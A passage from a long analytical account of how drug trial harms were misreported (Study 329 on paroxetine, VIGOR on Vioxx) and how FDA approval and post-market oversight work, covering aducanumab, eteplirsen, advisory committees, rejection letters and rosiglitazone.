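Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and 21 co-authors published the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a company ghostwrote the article for SmithKline Beecham, though the authors deny this. SmithKline Beecham sent the article to doctors who prescribed paroxetine to teenagers, a use the FDA never approved.

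In 2013 a group of researchers asked drug companies to correct misreported trials and offered to do the work themselves if the companies declined. GSK stood by the published article on Study 329, a trial of paroxetine. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, who were outside the company, then reanalysed the trial using its original protocol. Their paper, *Restoring Study 329* (2015), reported that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe.

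The reanalysis matched the company's own study report on effectiveness. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Two-thirds of the paroxetine group met the definition of a response, compared with 55% of the placebo group. Neither the differences in scores nor the difference in response rates was statistically significant. The 2001 article's only significant results came from four measures that did not appear in the protocol. The company's report said staff had added them in an analysis plan about two months before anyone saw the results by group. The reanalysts repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

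The two teams' accounts of the harms differ much more. The study report and the 2001 article put most of the suicidal events under "emotional lability", which a doctor might take to mean that a teenager cries easily. The reanalysts recoded the investigators' own descriptions with MedDRA, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. The last column of the table gives the result of a two-sided test comparing paroxetine with placebo.

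| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.02 |

Le Noury and colleagues did not run such tests, because they knew of no valid way to interpret them for harms. They also said other researchers could reasonably classify three of the cases differently. The p-values are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on who sorts the records.

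The 2001 paper also listed only the harms that affected at least 5% of patients. In a group of 93, a harm could affect four teenagers and be left out. The rule can hide more harms when coders use several names for one problem. If they record agitation as agitation, anxiety, nervousness, restlessness or emotional lability, a problem that affects one patient in ten can be left out because no single label reaches 5%.

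The grouping of events hid even more. The article counted 115 "nervous system" events on paroxetine, less than twice the 65 on placebo. But these included headaches and dizziness, which are common in any trial. Without them, there were 61 events on paroxetine, about four times the 15 on placebo.

The 2001 paper reported serious harms in 11 patients on paroxetine and two on placebo, but said the treating doctors had blamed paroxetine for only one of the 11. A doctor who sees one depressed patient become suicidal can't tell whether the drug or the illness is responsible. Comparing the two groups can show whether the drug is causing harm, but the doctors' opinions drew attention away from that comparison. Some of those opinions were also odd. One investigator who knew that a patient was on placebo called a suicidal event "definitely related to treatment" because the placebo had failed to help.

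The company's descriptions of why patients left the trial made some harms hard to see. Its report said six paroxetine patients left during the first eight weeks because of "intercurrent illness", meaning an illness that happened to arise during the trial. The reanalysts replaced that phrase with specific reasons and listed five paroxetine patients as leaving because they were suicidal, a reason the company's report gave for nobody. The 2001 paper also did not separately analyse the weeks when patients came off their pills. In those weeks, 19 paroxetine patients had 15 psychiatric events, eight of them severe, while nine placebo patients had one.

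GSK supplied about 77,000 pages of case report forms, which the team could read only one page at a time on a remote screen. At least 1,000 pages were missing. The team spent about a thousand hours reading the forms of 93 patients. For the 31 of them on paroxetine, they found 23 harms that nobody had copied into the study report's listings, 14% of the total. The share was 13% for placebo patients and 7% for imipramine patients. This suggests that the copying errors were careless, and that most of the distortion came from the labels, the groups and the 5% rule.

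### The authors' defence

Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016), in *Re: Restoring Study 329*, rejected the reanalysis. They said that academic psychiatrists had designed the trial, and that their abstract and text made clear that neither primary outcome had reached statistical significance. They also said they had added other measures because specialists had come to doubt that the original scale suited young people, and had done so before learning which patients took which drug. They considered the word "effective" justified because most results favored paroxetine and the drug worked in adults.

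On harms, they objected that the reanalysts had read the forms of a third of the patients, not chosen at random, had included the weeks after treatment, and had used a dictionary that did not exist at the time of the trial. They also accused the reanalysts of bias. Two of the reanalysts had declared that they had worked as experts for people suing GSK. They claimed in their letter that the coders knew which drug each patient had taken, but Le Noury and colleagues say they did all the coding blind.

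The accusation of bias is a good reason to check the reanalysts' judgement calls, and they posted their data so that others could. But the strongest evidence does not depend on those calls. The company's own report listed seven suicidal patients on paroxetine while the article listed five, and a reader could have spotted the headache problem from the article's own figures. The objection about the dictionary is also weak, because a suicide attempt could be recorded as one without MedDRA. Doctors could accept that the new measures of effectiveness were reasonable and still object to calling the drug "effective" after a trial that failed on both of the outcomes it was originally meant to be judged by.

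When FDA staff analyzed the trial by itself, the increase in suicidal events was not significant, an argument by Keller and colleagues that deserves more weight. The drug might have multiplied the risk by anything from 0.42 to 33.21. That range is too wide to be reassuring, but it means Study 329 alone could not prove the harm.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges on several matters, including its promotion of paroxetine for teenagers. The journal did not mark the article until September 30, 2025, when it added an "expression of concern", a notice that the article was under review. Three weeks earlier, a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) quotes a complaint from Peter Doshi, the Tamiflu reviewer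 and a *BMJ* editor, that the notice left out what the concerns were. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the consumer law Murgatroyd relied on did not cover a journal article. The journal had not finished its review when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) appeared the following week. According to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*, Murgatroyd has since sued again, asking only that Elsevier warn people before they pay to read the article.

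### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

In Study 329, the labels given to adverse events hid the harm. VIGOR labeled heart attacks correctly, but stopped counting them early and then credited the comparison drug with preventing them.

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach. In a trial called VIGOR, it assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to naproxen, an older painkiller, mainly to compare bleeding and other damage in the gut. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The article gave the percentages of patients who had heart attacks but not the number of patients, and it presented the difference between the two groups as a protective effect of naproxen.

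Five years later the journal's editors found that the authors had left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib, and recalculated the results in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

| Heart attacks | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (range compatible with the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
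| Patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| Patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The lower half of the table matters because the article suggested that the extra risk fell on the roughly 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin to protect their hearts. A doctor could conclude that rofecoxib was safe for everyone else. All three missing heart attacks were among those other patients, and the editors called the distinction between the two groups misleading.

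The editors also had a Merck memorandum dated July 5, 2000, which lawyers had obtained by subpoena. It showed that at least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication, and two weeks before they sent in the first of two revisions. A computer disk showed that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

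Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after the analysis's preset cut-off date, and that it had told FDA and the press about them in 2000 (Los Angeles Times, 2005). Gregory Curfman, the journal's executive editor, answered that the authors should have sent an update. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, and ten other authors from outside Merck defended the article in the journal in March 2006. One VIGOR investigator, Thomas Schnitzer of Northwestern University, told Pharm Exec that the researchers outside the company learned of the extra events only after publication.

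A cut-off date fixed in advance is usually a safeguard, because it stops a company from ending the count on a convenient day. But in VIGOR, the team counted gut damage for a month longer than heart problems, and the article did not mention this. Rofecoxib's advantage was that it caused less gut damage, so the benefit had an extra month to accumulate. A cut-off also doesn't prevent authors from adding a sentence about later events they already know of.

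Still, the three missing heart attacks mattered less than the explanation given for the gap between the two drugs. Even without them, patients on rofecoxib had more than four times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the gap could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. If rofecoxib were harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks. Studies of patients in ordinary care later estimated that it prevents about 14%. When researchers pooled 18 trials in 2004, they found that rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk, and the increase was much the same whether the comparison was naproxen, another painkiller or placebo. The trials available by the end of 2000 were already enough to show the increase.

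The FDA learned of the three heart attacks in August 2000, before the article came out, and in February 2001 it posted a review that counted all 20. The journal's editors saw the updated figures that year but assumed the events had happened too late to be included in the article. The correct count was public for nearly five years while the article remained uncorrected. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a commentary in the same journal. Lawsuits also revealed Merck's internal analyses of deaths in other rofecoxib trials.

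### Sorting the events again, without knowing the drug

Study 329 was one of many trials of antidepressants in young people, each too small to show whether the drugs made patients suicidal. Companies had also classified suicidal events differently, so FDA could not just add up their counts.

FDA instead had the companies search their records for any event that might have been suicidal, whatever label it carried, and write a short account of each one. Researchers at Columbia University recruited outside experts on suicide in young people, who read the accounts without knowing which treatment the patient had received. The experts classified each event as a suicide attempt, a suicidal thought, self-harm without any wish to die, or an accident. FDA's statisticians then matched the classifications to the treatments and combined the results of 24 trials.

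About 4% of patients on an antidepressant showed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with about 2% on placebo, or one extra patient for every 50 treated. None of the patients in these trials killed themselves. Keller and colleagues report that the most widely used class of antidepressants multiplied the risk by 1.96 on average, with a range of 1.28 to 2.98. That range is far narrower than Study 329's, and it excludes 1, which would mean no effect. In October 2004 FDA told manufacturers to put its most prominent warning, a box at the top of the label, on all antidepressants.

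The method corrects for biased labels because people outside the company made the final classification without knowing which treatment each patient received. It can't recover events that trial doctors never recorded. Trial staff didn't ask every patient about suicide in the same way. If patients with side effects talked to their doctors more, those doctors may have heard about more suicidal thoughts. The trials were also short and provide no evidence about deaths. Pooling trials later pointed to a possible risk of heart attacks from the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

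### Did the warning do harm?

Some researchers believe that the warnings hurt the people they were supposed to protect. In early 2026 Stephen Soumerai of Harvard Medical School and Christine Lu of the University of Sydney argued in the health news outlet STAT that there was strong evidence that the warnings had sharply reduced young people's access to all kinds of mental health care, not just pills. They feared that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a critic of these drugs, would make things worse. Gotzsche reprinted their article in *The Information War Over Antidepressants* with a commentary that called it "propaganda of the worst kind". He argued that the drugs' dangers are well documented, including violence and withdrawal symptoms that last for years.

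Neither side in this exchange is neutral, and the question is hard to answer. Researchers mostly study it by comparing prescriptions, doctor's visits and self-harm before and after 2004, but many other things changed at the same time, as with the heart trials before and after registration. If fewer teenagers received treatment and more of them died, the cause might be the warning, the economy, or a change in how hospitals record overdoses. Keller and colleagues called it an open question whether the drugs increase or decrease completed suicides.

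Both claims could also be true, since antidepressants could make one patient in 50 suicidal in the first weeks while the warning scared others away from drugs that would have helped them. Evidence that the warning did harm would be a reason to reword it, perhaps by also stating the risk of leaving depression untreated, but it would not cast doubt on the trials' finding. According to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, the 2015 reanalysis was unlikely to change prescribing because FDA had first warned about paroxetine in young people more than a decade earlier, but several experts thought it raised important questions about psychiatric research.

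### How much the journals leave out

Study 329 and VIGOR became famous because someone obtained internal documents, so they might not be typical. In *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016) searched 15 databases and found 28 evaluations that compared harms in published and unpublished accounts of trials. A median of 46% of the published documents contained information on harms, compared with 95% of the unpublished documents on the same trials. Someone who relied only on the published versions would have missed a median of 64% of the adverse events.

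The missing events changed the conclusions less than those figures suggest. When reviewers added unpublished data to a pooled analysis, the estimate of harm usually became more precise, but in most cases it did not change direction or become statistically significant. One reason may be that authors often leave out harms in both the treatment and comparison groups to save space. The omissions are more troubling for rare, serious events, because a few cases can change the conclusion. Le Noury and colleagues cite a review of 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs in which journal articles omitted 94 of the 151 deaths and eight of the 15 suicides that appeared in the trial summaries.

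*Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is based on a search for trials in teenagers up to April 2026, and it still describes safety reporting as incomplete.

### Signs that harms have been understated

Le Noury and colleagues ended their reanalysis with a list of ten barriers to accurate reporting of harms. Combined with what went wrong in VIGOR, it gives a reader these signs to look for:

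- The authors list only harms that affected more than a certain percentage of patients.
- A vague or unfamiliar term appears where a plain one would do. The doctor's original words will show what happened.
- Several similar terms have a few cases each, and nobody has added them up.
- A broad category mixes headaches and dizziness with psychiatric or heart problems.
- Mild and severe events count the same.
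- The authors count harms for a shorter time than benefits, or leave out the weeks when patients stop the drug.
- More patients left the drug group than the placebo group, and the reasons given are general ones such as "illness" or "lack of efficacy".
- The authors set aside events because the treating doctor thought them unrelated to the drug.
- They dismiss a difference as not significant when the trial was too small to detect it.
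- The trial has no placebo group, and the authors explain an excess of harm by saying that the comparison drug protects patients.
- The article has percentages or ratios but no numbers of patients.
- The company's study report, the registry or FDA's review contains more cases than the article.

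## Protecting the decision: outside advisers, dissenting staff and published reasons

After reviewers check an application, an FDA official decides whether the drug can go on sale and can set the reviewers' conclusions aside. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of FDA's parent department (HHS OIG), examined 24 approvals and found that FDA had granted three of them despite concerns from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both.

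FDA allows officials to overrule a reviewer, which can be the right choice because reviewers are sometimes too cautious and often disagree with one another. The main protection is that other people can see the disagreement and ask the official to justify the decision.

### From the review to the decision

At FDA, specialists in each discipline write their own review and recommendation, and a team leader draws these together. The head of the division that handles the illness decides most applications. If the drug's active ingredient is new, the director of the office above the division decides. The director of FDA's drug centre can overrule either of them.

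When the evidence is borderline, approval can depend on who decides. Researchers from the FDA and Stanford University searched 912 applications and found 22 that had needed extra rounds of review mainly because of doubts about effectiveness. Endpoints News' *When efficacy is borderline* reports that seven of the 22 companies won approval without supplying any new data. Division directors approved eight of the drugs with issues still unresolved. None of the decisions cited the reasoning in an earlier one, and some changed only because a different division had taken over the drug.

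Staff who disagree with a decision usually try to resolve the disagreement informally. If that fails, they can start a formal dispute. A review board then reports to the FDA commissioner, who makes the final decision. Only one of the 24 drugs the inspector general examined led to a formal dispute. A reviewer can also dissent by refusing to change a written review. A 2007 law requires FDA to publish its reviews of a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it, along with a summary of any disagreements within the team and how officials resolved them.

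FDA can also ask an *advisory committee*, a panel of mostly outside scientists and doctors, to discuss an application in public. The agency chooses the questions and does not have to follow the vote. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the 2007 law requires FDA to consult a committee before approval or explain why it did not.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials with identical designs, whose primary outcome was a score for memory and daily functioning. In March 2019 an interim analysis suggested that neither trial was likely to succeed, and Biogen stopped both. But results from patients' later visits were still arriving, and once Biogen's statisticians added them, one trial had succeeded. Patients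 on the high dose had declined 22% less than patients on placebo in that trial, and 2% more in the other.

A split result is much weaker evidence than a single success. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 drugs entering phase 3 work, a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten, and an inert drug passes one trial in 40. A drug that succeeds in its only trial has about a 94% chance of working, but a drug that succeeds in one trial and fails in another has about a 61% chance. Almost every earlier drug for slowing Alzheimer's had failed, so 30 in 100 is far too high here. If five in 100 such drugs work, the chance after a split result is about 16%. These figures assume that both trials ran to the end.

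Biogen took the problem to FDA, and the two worked together to explain it. Biogen's main explanation was that fewer patients in the failed trial had received the full high dose. That may be true, but the company looked for it only after seeing which trial had failed.

FDA encourages meetings with sponsors, and a company with contradictory results has good reason to ask for help. But the FDA staff who helped Biogen interpret its data also had to judge it, and they kept poor records of their dealings with the company. FDA's file lists five meetings with Biogen between July 2019 and July 2020, while a congressional investigation counted at least 40. According to HHS OIG, FDA's internal review could not establish the number but concluded that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects".

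In November 2020, FDA put four questions to its advisory committee on nervous system drugs, which had 11 voting members.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the successful trial, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
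| Considering everything, is the successful trial primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on a basis that the committee had not voted on. Biogen had applied for ordinary approval, which requires evidence that the drug benefits patients. FDA instead used *accelerated approval*, which allows it to approve a drug for a serious illness because of its effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. The surrogate was the reduction in plaques, and Biogen had to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

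The agency's staff had split three ways. The lead medical reviewer and the clinical pharmacologists wanted ordinary approval, while the statisticians opposed any approval. The directors of the drug centre, the office of new drugs and the neuroscience office chose accelerated approval. They argued that patients in the successful trial whose plaques shrank more had also declined less, and that similar drugs in development showed the same pattern. They also gave weight to how badly patients needed a treatment, and noted that Biogen would still have to run another trial.

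The statistical reviewer objected that trials Biogen had designed to measure patients' decline were being used as evidence about plaques, and that nobody had shown a convincing link between the two.

Three of the committee's members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, said the approval was probably the worst in recent American history.

The directors had a reasonable case that aducanumab clears plaques, since no committee member had voted against that. Their inference that fewer plaques would mean slower decline was much weaker, because the drug had cleared plaques in the failed trial too, without helping the patients. FDA could have called the committee back and asked whether plaques were a good enough surrogate. This would have taken a few months and given the agency outside advice on the argument it relied on.

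In 2022 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, limited its coverage of aducanumab to patients in certain trials. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so anyone is unlikely to find out whether it works. Lecanemab, which Biogen helped develop and which also clears plaques, won accelerated approval in January 2023. FDA converted this to ordinary approval later that year, after a confirmatory trial showed a benefit to patients. That result supports the directors' theory that clearing plaques helps patients, but the theory was still a guess when they approved aducanumab in 2021.

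### Eteplirsen and the inspector general's other cases

The one formal dispute in the inspector general's sample concerned eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The surrogate was dystrophin, a protein these patients lack. FDA's review team thought the drug raised dystrophin too little to be likely to help. The director of the drug centre disagreed, citing the lack of treatments and arguing that, without approval, the company would run out of money to study this drug and similar ones.

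The director of the office that led the review formally disputed her decision and her unusual involvement, including speaking at the advisory committee meeting and making clear that she intended to approve the drug whatever the team concluded. The commissioner upheld her decision in 2016 and found her involvement appropriate.

A company's finances are not evidence of whether its drug works, and if regulators consider them, a company can improve its case by being close to bankruptcy. The eteplirsen approval also affected later drugs. Between 2019 and 2021, FDA approved three more Duchenne drugs with similar effects on dystrophin. The medical reviewer of one did not see clear evidence that it met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. The FDA and Stanford researchers wanted officials to cite past decisions so that approvals would be more consistent, but eteplirsen is a reason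 for caution, because one lenient decision can lower the standard for every similar drug.

The third drug, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, was supposed to prevent premature births. All its reviewers eventually supported approval, but only after three rounds of review and a promise of another trial. That trial later failed to confirm a benefit.

The inspector general found three worrying approvals among 24, but this can't be used to estimate how many accelerated approvals are unsound. The office chose ten of the drugs because people it interviewed had raised concerns about them, and drew the other 14 at random. It examined whether FDA had departed from its usual practice, not whether any decision was correct. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, it found that FDA had relied on analyses outside the company's original plan.

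The inspector general recommended that FDA keep better records of its meetings with companies, and FDA agreed. The inspector general also recommended that FDA define which applications must go to an internal council on accelerated approvals, which Congress had created in 2022, but FDA declined. The HHS OIG page on the review lists both recommendations as closed on May 18, 2026, the first implemented and the second not. Officials can therefore still decide case by case whether to consult the council about a disputed drug.

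### Who sits on the committees

Outside advisers are useful only if the company has no influence over them. Members of FDA's advisory committees must declare their financial interests before each meeting, and FDA can exclude them or grant a waiver if it needs their expertise. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 17 meetings of committees that discuss opioids. FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting and excluded someone 15 times in total, about 3% of the invitations. FDA had not finished guidance that a law had required more than 13 years earlier, so the auditors could not point the public to the rules behind those choices.

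Most of these rules concern scientists with money at stake. Committees also include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative, who seldom have investments in drug companies but often belong to groups that drug companies fund. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings with votes between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that received money from a drug company that year. At 11%, the group's funders included the company whose drug was under review, and the representatives often did not disclose the tie at the meeting. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers counted a group as having no such donors if they could not find any.

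The share for consumer representatives was highest on the nervous system committee, at 89% of meetings. That committee considered both aducanumab and eteplirsen. It voted 8 to 6 that the evidence for eteplirsen was insufficient, and three of the six votes in the drug's favour came from consumer and patient representatives. This doesn't show that funding influenced the vote, because Kanter and Mankowitz did not study how anyone voted, and relatives of dying children have other reasons to want a drug approved.

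Excluding everyone with such ties would be a mistake. Earlier surveys found that 68% to 83% of patient groups took industry money, so a ban would remove many of the people who know the illness best. BioSpace's *The FDA needs a patient-first vision* argues for including them in the case of rare diseases, because families facing a fatal illness may reasonably accept more uncertainty than a regulator would. Disclosure would take little effort. Kanter and Mankowitz suggest that FDA ask about these ties more clearly, since the relevant part takes up about 2% of its form, and publish the permissions it gives to members whose ties might make them look biased.

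A larger recent problem is that FDA hardly used the committees. *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, by Public Citizen, a campaign group critical of the administration, counts 15 days of FDA committee meetings in 2025, a fall of 63%. McKenzie's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* reports that FDA held no meeting on a drug application between July 2025 and April 30, 2026. At the July meeting, advisers voted 10 to 1 that two companies had not shown that an antipsychotic worked for post-traumatic stress disorder, and FDA rejected the application. When meetings resumed, a panel opposed one AstraZeneca cancer drug by 6 votes to 3 and supported another by 7 to 1.

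In the same article, Kristina Capiak of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little suggested that staff shortages, changes of leadership and stricter rules on ties to industry might explain the gap. Some officials also doubt that the meetings are worth the effort. *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled* (Sutter, 2026) reported one official's complaint that too many members arrive unprepared.

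### Publishing rejection letters

When FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a *complete response letter* listing the problems. For decades it kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors, doctors and patients had to rely on the company's account.

That account was often incomplete. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases and published the results in the *BMJ*. The press releases contained only 14% of the individual criticisms in the letters. Thirty-two letters asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and the companies mentioned the request in 19 of those cases. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients on the drug, and only one company told the public.

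In July 2025 FDA posted more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it had since approved, some of which were already public in the approval files. The more important change came that September, when FDA posted about 90 letters on pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Anyone can now compare a company's account of a rejection with the letter itself, which only FDA staff could do in 2015. If a company describes a demand for a new trial as a request for "additional information", its investors can check the letter. Other companies can also see why FDA refused a similar drug, which partly meets the Stanford team's request for a database of past decisions.

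The letters give FDA's final position but leave out the argument that led to it, so a reader can't tell whether the statisticians and the medical reviewers disagreed. FDA also removes commercial secrets before publication. It publishes the reviews themselves for drugs it approves, but not normally for drugs it rejects. An official who wrongly overrules a reviewer to reject a drug is therefore harder to catch than one who does so to approve it. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, interviewed 38 experts on FDA's openness and found that disclosure about product approvals still varied between parts of the agency, usually because some are legally required to disclose more than others.

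### One trial, and advice that changes

Aducanumab is also relevant to FDA's move towards accepting a single pivotal trial. FDA could see the conflict only because Biogen had run two trials. Had Biogen run just the successful one, FDA would have seen a drug that slowed decline and cleared plaques, with a biological explanation for both. Under the policy that Prasad and Makary announced in February 2026, that might have been enough for approval.

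It is unclear how far the policy still applies. *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that the announcement changed FDA's policy but not the law. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials were worried about how Makary and Prasad had developed and announced the policy.

In July, after both men had left, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas told Congress that two of their other journal articles did not represent FDA policy, as BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* reports. His comments did not cover the one-trial article, but the same reasoning seems to apply to it.

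The June draft guidance stops short of endorsing a one-trial default, but one law firm, in Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, thinks it could shift the burden onto FDA to justify asking for a second trial. Companies will probably cite the draft to strengthen their case against paying for another trial. But FDA marks the draft "Not for implementation", and a reviewer who wants two trials can still ask for them.

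Companies have faced larger reversals. BioSpace reports that over the past two years FDA has withdrawn advice that earlier leaders gave to makers of rare-disease drugs, and that some recommendations changed again after Makary and Prasad left. In October the agency announced a new plan for reviewing these drugs. One analyst told Jensen (2026), in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, that the plan would leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

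The agency's leaders have kept changing too. By June, acting directors led both of the centres that review medicines, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), and the drug centre was on at least its sixth head since January 2025. On November 30 the health secretary announced that Sara Brenner would replace Diamantas as acting commissioner. The White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent job that month. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the permanent post to stay unfilled for the rest of Donald Trump's term.

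A phase 3 trial can last for years, so a company may design it on one official's advice and submit the results to another. A special protocol assessment gives some protection, because FDA can abandon an agreed design only for limited reasons. Advice from an ordinary meeting does not have this protection.

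## Following the drug after approval

Millions of people may take a drug in the first few years after the FDA approves it, including people the trials excluded because they were too old, too ill or taking other medicines. Harms that the trials missed may then appear, but someone has to notice them and work out whether the drug caused them.

### Reports from doctors and patients

Anyone in the United States can report a suspected side effect to FDA. Doctors and patients do so voluntarily, but a company that learns of a serious side effect missing from the drug's label must tell FDA within 15 days. According to UA.News' *In the US, 55% of summary medical device reports were filed late*, the agency is combining its reporting systems into one, which should publish reports in real time.

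Reports work well for illnesses that people seldom get without the drug. A few cases of liver failure in healthy young adults taking the drug are suspicious even if nobody knows how many people took it. But reports can't show how common a harm is, because they lack a *denominator*, the number of people who took the drug, and because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

Suppose FDA has 200 reports of liver failure for drug A, which 10 million people took, and 20 for drug B, which 500,000 people took. That is 20 reports per million patients for A and 40 for B. But if doctors reported one in ten cases for A, an old drug, and half the cases for B, which had been in the news, the true rate is higher for A, at 200 cases per million patients compared with 80 for B.

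Reports are least useful when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people with diabetes have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises that to 28. A doctor who treats 50 such patients would expect about one heart attack a year with or without the drug, so would have no reason to report one.

### Searching insurance and hospital records

Insurers' records do have a denominator, because they show who collected a prescription and who later went into hospital. In 2007 Congress told FDA to build a system for searching such records, now called Sentinel, that would cover at least 100 million people by 2012. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records, run the same program sent by FDA, and send back mostly counts and summaries.

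After FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner, in 2010, it received far more reports of serious bleeding for the drug than for warfarin, the older alternative. But doctors knew that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it. In 2012, FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to search the insurance records of new users of both drugs and did not find a higher rate of bleeding on dabigatran.

That comparison can also mislead, because doctors chose who got which drug, and the two groups may have differed in ways the records don't show. Statisticians can match patients by age, illnesses and other medicines, but not by anything the insurer never recorded. They can be fairly confident that a drug multiplies a risk by five, but much less confident that one raises it by 20%.

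### Orders and restrictions

If neither source settles the matter, someone has to run a study. According to FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, before 2007 FDA could require one after approval only if the drug had accelerated approval, the company had postponed its trials in children, or FDA had relied on animal tests because human trials would have been unethical. Otherwise it depended on companies' promises to run studies. The 2007 law, which also extended trial registration, let FDA order a study of any serious risk that it knew of or had reason to suspect.

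The same law let FDA order changes to a drug's label and restrict how doctors use a drug. Some restrictions require only a leaflet, while others require doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol in a programme before a patient can get the drug. FDA had already used this approach in 1998, when it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy on condition that women who could become pregnant took regular pregnancy tests.

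Restrictions can also keep a drug from people who need it. Patients on clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, had to have frequent blood tests, and pharmacies could not dispense it without the results. FDA ended the programme in 2025, partly because it had made the drug harder to get.

### Rosiglitazone

In 1999, FDA approved rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GSK sold as Avandia, because it lowered blood sugar. Lower blood sugar was a surrogate, like the shrinking plaques in the aducanumab trials. Doctors hoped it would mean fewer heart attacks, which kill many people with diabetes.

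The evidence on rosiglitazone and heart attacks was spread across dozens of trials, many of them unpublished. In 2004 GSK settled a New York lawsuit over its reporting of the paroxetine trials, and the settlement required it to post its trial results on a public website (Medical Xpress, 2010). GSK pooled its own rosiglitazone trials and told FDA in August 2006 that they showed about 31% more heart problems caused by poor blood supply, but neither GSK nor FDA warned the public.

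Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and the statistician Kathy Wolski could use the trial results without GSK's permission because they were online. *The Blow Up* recounts that they looked at 116 trials and used the 42 that lasted at least 24 weeks, had a comparison group and had recorded heart attacks and deaths. *Study indicates diabetes drug linked to cardiovascular death* (Tanne, 2007) gives the totals as 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 12,283 on other treatments or placebo.

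Adding up the heart attacks across all the trials gives a misleading comparison, because the trials differed in length and in the share of patients who took rosiglitazone. There were 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone (0.55% of patients) and 72 in the comparison groups (0.59%), which makes the drug look slightly safer. In ADOPT, which followed patients for about four years and produced 68 of the 158 heart attacks, only a third of the patients took rosiglitazone. Many of the short trials, which had few heart attacks, gave it to most of their patients.

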